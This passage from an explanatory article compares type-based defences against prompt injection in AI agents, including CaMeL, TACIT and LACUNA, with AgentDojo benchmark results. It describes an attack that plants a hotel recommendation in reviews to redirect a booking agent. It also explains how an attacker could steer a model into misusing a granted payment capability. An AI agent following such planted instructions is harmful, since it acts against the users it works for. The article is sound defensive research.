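| Gemini 2.5 Pro, LACUNA | 63.2%, 0 | 56.3%, 4 | 42.9%, 2 | 63.6%, 1 |
| o4-mini (high), CaMeL | 62.5%, 1 | 81.4%, 0 | 68.6%, 0 | 74.3%, 0 |
| o4-mini (high), TACIT | 59.0%, 0 | 52.9%, 0 | 47.6%, 0 | 68.6%, 1 |
| o4-mini (high), LACUNA | 66.0%, 0 | 55.5%, 0 | 49.5%, 1 | 71.4%, 0 |

(TACIT's own paper gives 574 attacks for the workspace domain, but its percentages there fit 560.)

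TACIT's one failure is an artifact of AgentDojo's scoring. The user asked the agent to book one hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the first hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and AgentDojo counts any mention of the attacker's hotel as a successful attack.

Eight of 1,898 attacks succeeded against LACUNA. Zhao and colleagues see this as consistent with a limit they acknowledge, which is that types do not stop an attacker from steering the model into misusing something the task needs. The table has no rows for unprotected agents, so it does not show how many of the other attacks would have failed without the types.

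None of the three systems is clearly the most useful. CaMeL did much better than the others on workspace and Slack tasks with o4-mini, but it failed almost completely on travel tasks with Gemini. Its published Slack scores of 48.6% and 68.6% are far above the 21% to 29% that Zhou and colleagues measured under attack with newer models and policies enabled. They are closer to the 52% to 80% that CaMeL reached with policies disabled, so the two groups may have tested it under different policies.

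### What the types leave to the programmer

Capability types block only the effects whose capabilities the programmer withholds. If the invoice hole from the start of this section has `pay` in scope, a model following an attacker's instructions can call it. Capture checking would stop the call only if `pay` needed a capability that the hole lacked, or if the programmer required the hole's result to come from a pure function. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the compiler enforces the granted permissions but cannot determine which permissions a task needs. This is another reason to prefer ELBA's explicit list of definitions, which a reviewer can read.

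Even a minimal list leaves room for harm. An agent that pays invoices needs the capability to pay, and the type of `pay` does not show whether 12,500 cents is the right amount. Zhao and colleagues suggest human review and tests for such errors, and propose refinement types as a partial remedy. For example, a payment hole could require an amount below a fixed limit. Odersky and colleagues suggest adding run-time checks to the library's operations, such as limiting how often an agent may call an operation or logging every use. Either measure would limit the damage from a wrong payment without preventing the payment itself.

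The guarantees also require the compiler to forbid language features that bypass its checks. Even then, Scala's types don't restrict an external program once it starts. TACIT lets an agent launch only external commands that the programmer has listed, and Odersky and colleagues recommend keeping that list short and specific. They also recommend running security-critical systems inside a sandbox.
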